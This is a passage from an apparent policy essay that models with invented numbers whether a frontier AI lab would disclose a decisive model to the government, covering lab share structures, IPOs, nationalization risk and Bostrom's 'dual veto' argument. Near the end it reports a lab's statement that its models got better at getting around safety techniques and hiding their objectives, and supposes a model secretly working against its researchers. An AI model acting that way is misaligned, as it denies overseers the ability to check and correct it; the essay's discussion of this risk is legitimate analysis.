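| 0.3 | 50 | 30 | Tells |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | Stays silent |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | Refuses |

The lab's choice changes at p = 0.5. When p is 1, telling means handing over the model, and the lab refuses. It would refuse even if officials were certain to discover the model, since B and D add up to only 80.

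The value of p depends on what the lab offers. Simply notifying the government might carry a small risk of losing control, and allowing it to test the model might carry a larger one. Transferring control means losing it by definition. A lab with these numbers would therefore give notice, and perhaps a briefing or access for testing, but it would not hand over the model. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this in 2026.

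The example may set D too low, because officials who discovered a hidden model might seize it, making D larger than L. If D were 120, the left side would rise to 80, and the lab would tell even at p = 0.6. Officials can therefore encourage labs to come forward by treating secretive labs harshly, which raises D, or by treating open ones gently, which lowers p. In June 2026, officials shut down the models of a lab that had told them its release date, which probably raised p for every lab.

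The model also leaves out duty. Some executives would tell the government because they thought it was right, and the only way to include this motive is to add it to B.

### What the state can offer

Money is a small part of B. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced its first public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, reports that before the offering Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

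Anthropic needs electricity and building permits more than cash. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, apparently using a broader count, and expects it to need more. A government can speed up or delay the construction of data centers and power plants.

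The state could also limit a lab's legal exposure. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Only a government could cover a loss too large for private insurers.

A government could probably help a lab most by restraining its rivals, because no lab can do that alone. Bostrom suggests that a government could restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, or waive antitrust rules so that the leading company could buy its competitors. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company repeats there that it will not slow down alone. A lab that wants time for safety work therefore needs someone who can slow its competitors down.

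Unfortunately, B and p tend to rise together. Officials can warn banks about a new hacking tool after a single briefing, and the lab gives up little. But a government that shut down a lab's competitors would expect a say in what the lab did next.

### The chance and cost of being found out

Many people at a frontier lab could reveal a secret. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned publicly that the labs were "gambling with our lives" while lawyers prepared the company's share offering. A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Neither disclosed a hidden model, but people willing to say such things in public might well tell the government about one.

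A lab's investors can also inform the government. More than half of Amazon's record profit in one quarter came from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), yet Amazon's chief executive told officials about the gap in Fable's safeguards.

A stock market listing probably raises q further. Bostrom gives disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections and closer scrutiny as reasons AI companies had stayed private. American securities law forbids a listed company from misleading investors, though it does not require the company to announce every important discovery immediately. A chief executive who knew about a decisive model would have to choose every public statement about research carefully.

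But automation might make secrets easier to keep as labs approach decisive capability, when secrecy would matter most. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If AI systems do most of the work, fewer people need to know about a breakthrough.

Being caught hiding a model would probably do serious harm to any lab that sells to businesses. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Officials would be angrier about a hidden model than they were about a refused contract term. Bostrom notes that they can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities, so a lab that lied about a model would risk legal penalties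 as well as embarrassment.

Even so, executives may take the chance. In his January essay, Amodei himself warned that AI companies would be tempted to play down risks and hide alarming test results, according to Axios. He wrote that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, AI is "such a glittering prize" that society finds it very hard to restrain.

### What the founders would lose

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and $1.6 trillion by the end of that week (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The valuation clearly includes a great deal of expected growth, and an order that stopped the company from selling its best models would threaten that valuation.

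OpenAI has yet to go public. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) connected the wait with worries about safety. Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A lab about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a fight with the government, but an equally strong reason not to invite a review that might delay its next product.

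Duties to investors would probably not prevent either company from telling the government. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. Its directors could say that doing so served that mission even if the share price fell.

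The founders would lose something different from what the shareholders would lose. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes two special shares that separate control of Anthropic from its value. A company set up for the founders owns a "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust owns a "Class T" share that lets it appoint most of the board. Neither share carries a claim on the company's wealth. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that shareholders might find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

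Other labs also separate votes from ownership. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns 26% of the stock but appoints the whole board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of the stock and controls 61% of the votes.

If the state took over a lab, the Constitution would entitle shareholders, including the founders, to fair compensation, but no payment would let the founders decide what happened to the model. For the few people with voting control who decide whether to tell the government, the largest personal loss would therefore be power, and outsiders cannot easily estimate how much they value it.

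### Leaders who might prefer to keep power

In the worst case, a lab's leaders would want the model so that they could rule. Bostrom points out that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. Writers on AI-enabled coups argue that a small group controlling such systems would need far fewer people to obey it. That group might be in a government or in a lab.

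For a leader with that ambition, L would be so large that no realistic help or penalty could outweigh it. He would either tell the state nothing that might lead officials to the model, or tell them only enough to stop them from looking further.

There is no evidence that anyone running a frontier lab plans this, and some have said they are uneasy about their own power. Amodei said that power in the industry became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is a large sacrifice, but it would leave their votes unchanged, because money and control are separate at Anthropic, as the Class F share shows.

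Altman also wrote in June that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). That is an argument against a private monopoly, but it would be an equally good reason to refuse to hand a model to the US government.

The fear of a coup also gives honest lab leaders a reason not to bring in the government. A president could misuse a decisive model as badly as a chief executive could, and a lab that handed it over would remove one of the few obstacles to that misuse. From outside, an executive who refuses for this reason looks much like one who wants the power himself. A useful test is whether he is willing to tell several bodies, such as Congress and the courts as well as the White House, and to let them stop him from using the model, as an executive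 worried about tyranny should be.

### How likely telling is to cost control

The same share structure that protects Anthropic's founders from investors may let the government take control cheaply. Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million, and taking 51% would cost $102 million. At Anthropic, it could try to take only the two special shares. A court would have to value shares that carry control but no claim on profits, and Porcaro thinks their value might be far below the roughly $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to list.

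Porcaro considers a government seizure of a lab unlikely soon, and it would face serious obstacles. A court might hold that the president needed Congress's approval, shareholders would sue, and engineers might leave, though losing them would matter less if AI did most of the research. One situation in which he imagines a seizure is when a lab is "90% of the way" to an especially dangerous technology, which is very close to when a lab would have to decide whether to tell the government.

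Milder proposals are already circulating. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior administration officials held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal shareholdings or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Neither idea depends on a lab having a decisive model. If the state might take a stake anyway, the lab loses less by telling, because p should include only the extra risk that disclosure creates.

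Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier to nationalize than ordinary defense contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. Huge profits would make it a more attractive target.

A reputation for caution may not help a lab. Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). During the Pentagon dispute, Trump wrote of its technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it" (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*), though a president could hardly say that about a model with decisive capability.

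This suggests that p is low for a routine model and much higher for a decisive one. The 2026 cases are therefore a poor guide to p at the last stage, and they probably make telling the government look safer than it would be.

### Whether officials could handle the model

A lab may also stay silent because it thinks the government would do the job badly. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, argues that government ownership would leave officials to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. Competition normally settles these questions by trial and error, and officials have no substitute for it.

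Speed is a more serious problem. Bostrom compares AGI development to a military campaign, where commanders in the field have to rely on judgment because events move too fast for any code of regulations. The faster AI advances, the more the outcome depends on who is in charge.

In 2026, American and British government testers caught problems that the labs had missed. But many agencies were slow to get Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department shut down Fable over safeguards that, by Anthropic's account, the department's own testers had rated highly.

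The government thus has skilled people, but senior officials do not always listen to them. This is a good reason not to let officials run a frontier lab, but a much weaker reason to deny them access for testing, which they have shown they can do. Officials also cannot become competent with models they have never seen, so a lab that stays silent because the state lacks expertise helps to prolong that lack.

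### Bostrom's case for private labs under public rules

Bostrom offers a principled argument for telling the government without handing over the model. Under what he calls "open global investment", private companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would regulate them. He thinks the present situation resembles this, and that nationalization would make it worse.

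He argues partly from the balance of power. When a company builds AGI under regulation, both the company and the state can stop a dangerous use of it, which he calls a "dual veto". In a government project only the state could, and the work would probably be secret. Private ownership also relies on property law that courts have applied for centuries, while a new institution would be untested.

His other argument is about fairness. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He compares such a project with world stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership and 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal share and nobody else had any.

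These figures are a better measure of wealth than of control. Anthropic's listing brought it closer to Bostrom's model, but it offered only about 5% of the company, and the founders kept most of the votes. Foreign buyers can share in the profits without real influence over the technology. Bostrom would accept special shares for founders, but he says votes should ideally be spread widely too. Some critics also object to such large rewards for founders they believe have made the world more dangerous. Governments could tax much of that wealth, but that would not redistribute the votes.

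Bostrom wants governments to make nationalization difficult by promising in laws and treaties not to do it and by letting companies keep data centers in several countries. He also suggests that groups of foreign countries could hold keys that could shut down American data centers if Washington broke its promises. Believable promises would lower p and make labs more willing to talk. But a lab would have to get them long before it had a decisive model, since a president who had just learned of one would be very unlikely to give foreigners a way to switch it off.

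Bostrom's argument supports refusing to transfer control, but it does not justify secrecy. The state cannot use its half of a dual veto on a model it does not know about, so a lab that hid its best model would hold both vetoes. Bostrom suggests that in a fast-moving period a company might meet regularly with a government task force of technical experts and senior officials, or have government representatives on its premises.

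### What would change the answer

Different circumstances would change the model's terms. The numbers below are again invented, and the last column gives the value of p above which the lab would not tell the government.

| Situation | B | q | D | L | Highest p at which the lab tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Short lead | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 0.83 |
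| Frightening alignment result | 50 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | Tells even at p = 1 |
| Lab inside a large public company | 10 | 0.7 | 80 | 100 | 0.66 |

A lab with a short lead, such as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, has less to lose by telling the government, but a delay would hurt it more. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's plan depends on recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A lab three weeks ahead might willingly describe its model to officials but resist a one-month review unless its competitors had to stop too.

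Of the cases compared here, only a frightening alignment result could lead a lab to give up control. If researchers found that a model was secretly working against them, owning it would be worth much less, and government help would be worth more because another lab might be about to make the same mistake. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, so he should take such a finding very seriously. But the evidence may never be clear. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. If the result were ambiguous, executives could still believe that they can fix the problem themselves.

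A lab inside a large public company, such as Google DeepMind, needs less from the state because its parent already has security staff, data centers and lobbyists. But other points favor telling. More people would hear about a breakthrough, and officials could punish the parent's other businesses if it hid one. The parent would also survive the loss of its lab, while a standalone company like Anthropic might not. The researchers would not make the decision, however. At Alphabet, Google's parent, founders and other leaders hold shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one or none. At Meta, Zuckerberg alone could decide. Meta and Google were also no quicker than OpenAI and Anthropic to admit their models' break-ins in 2026.
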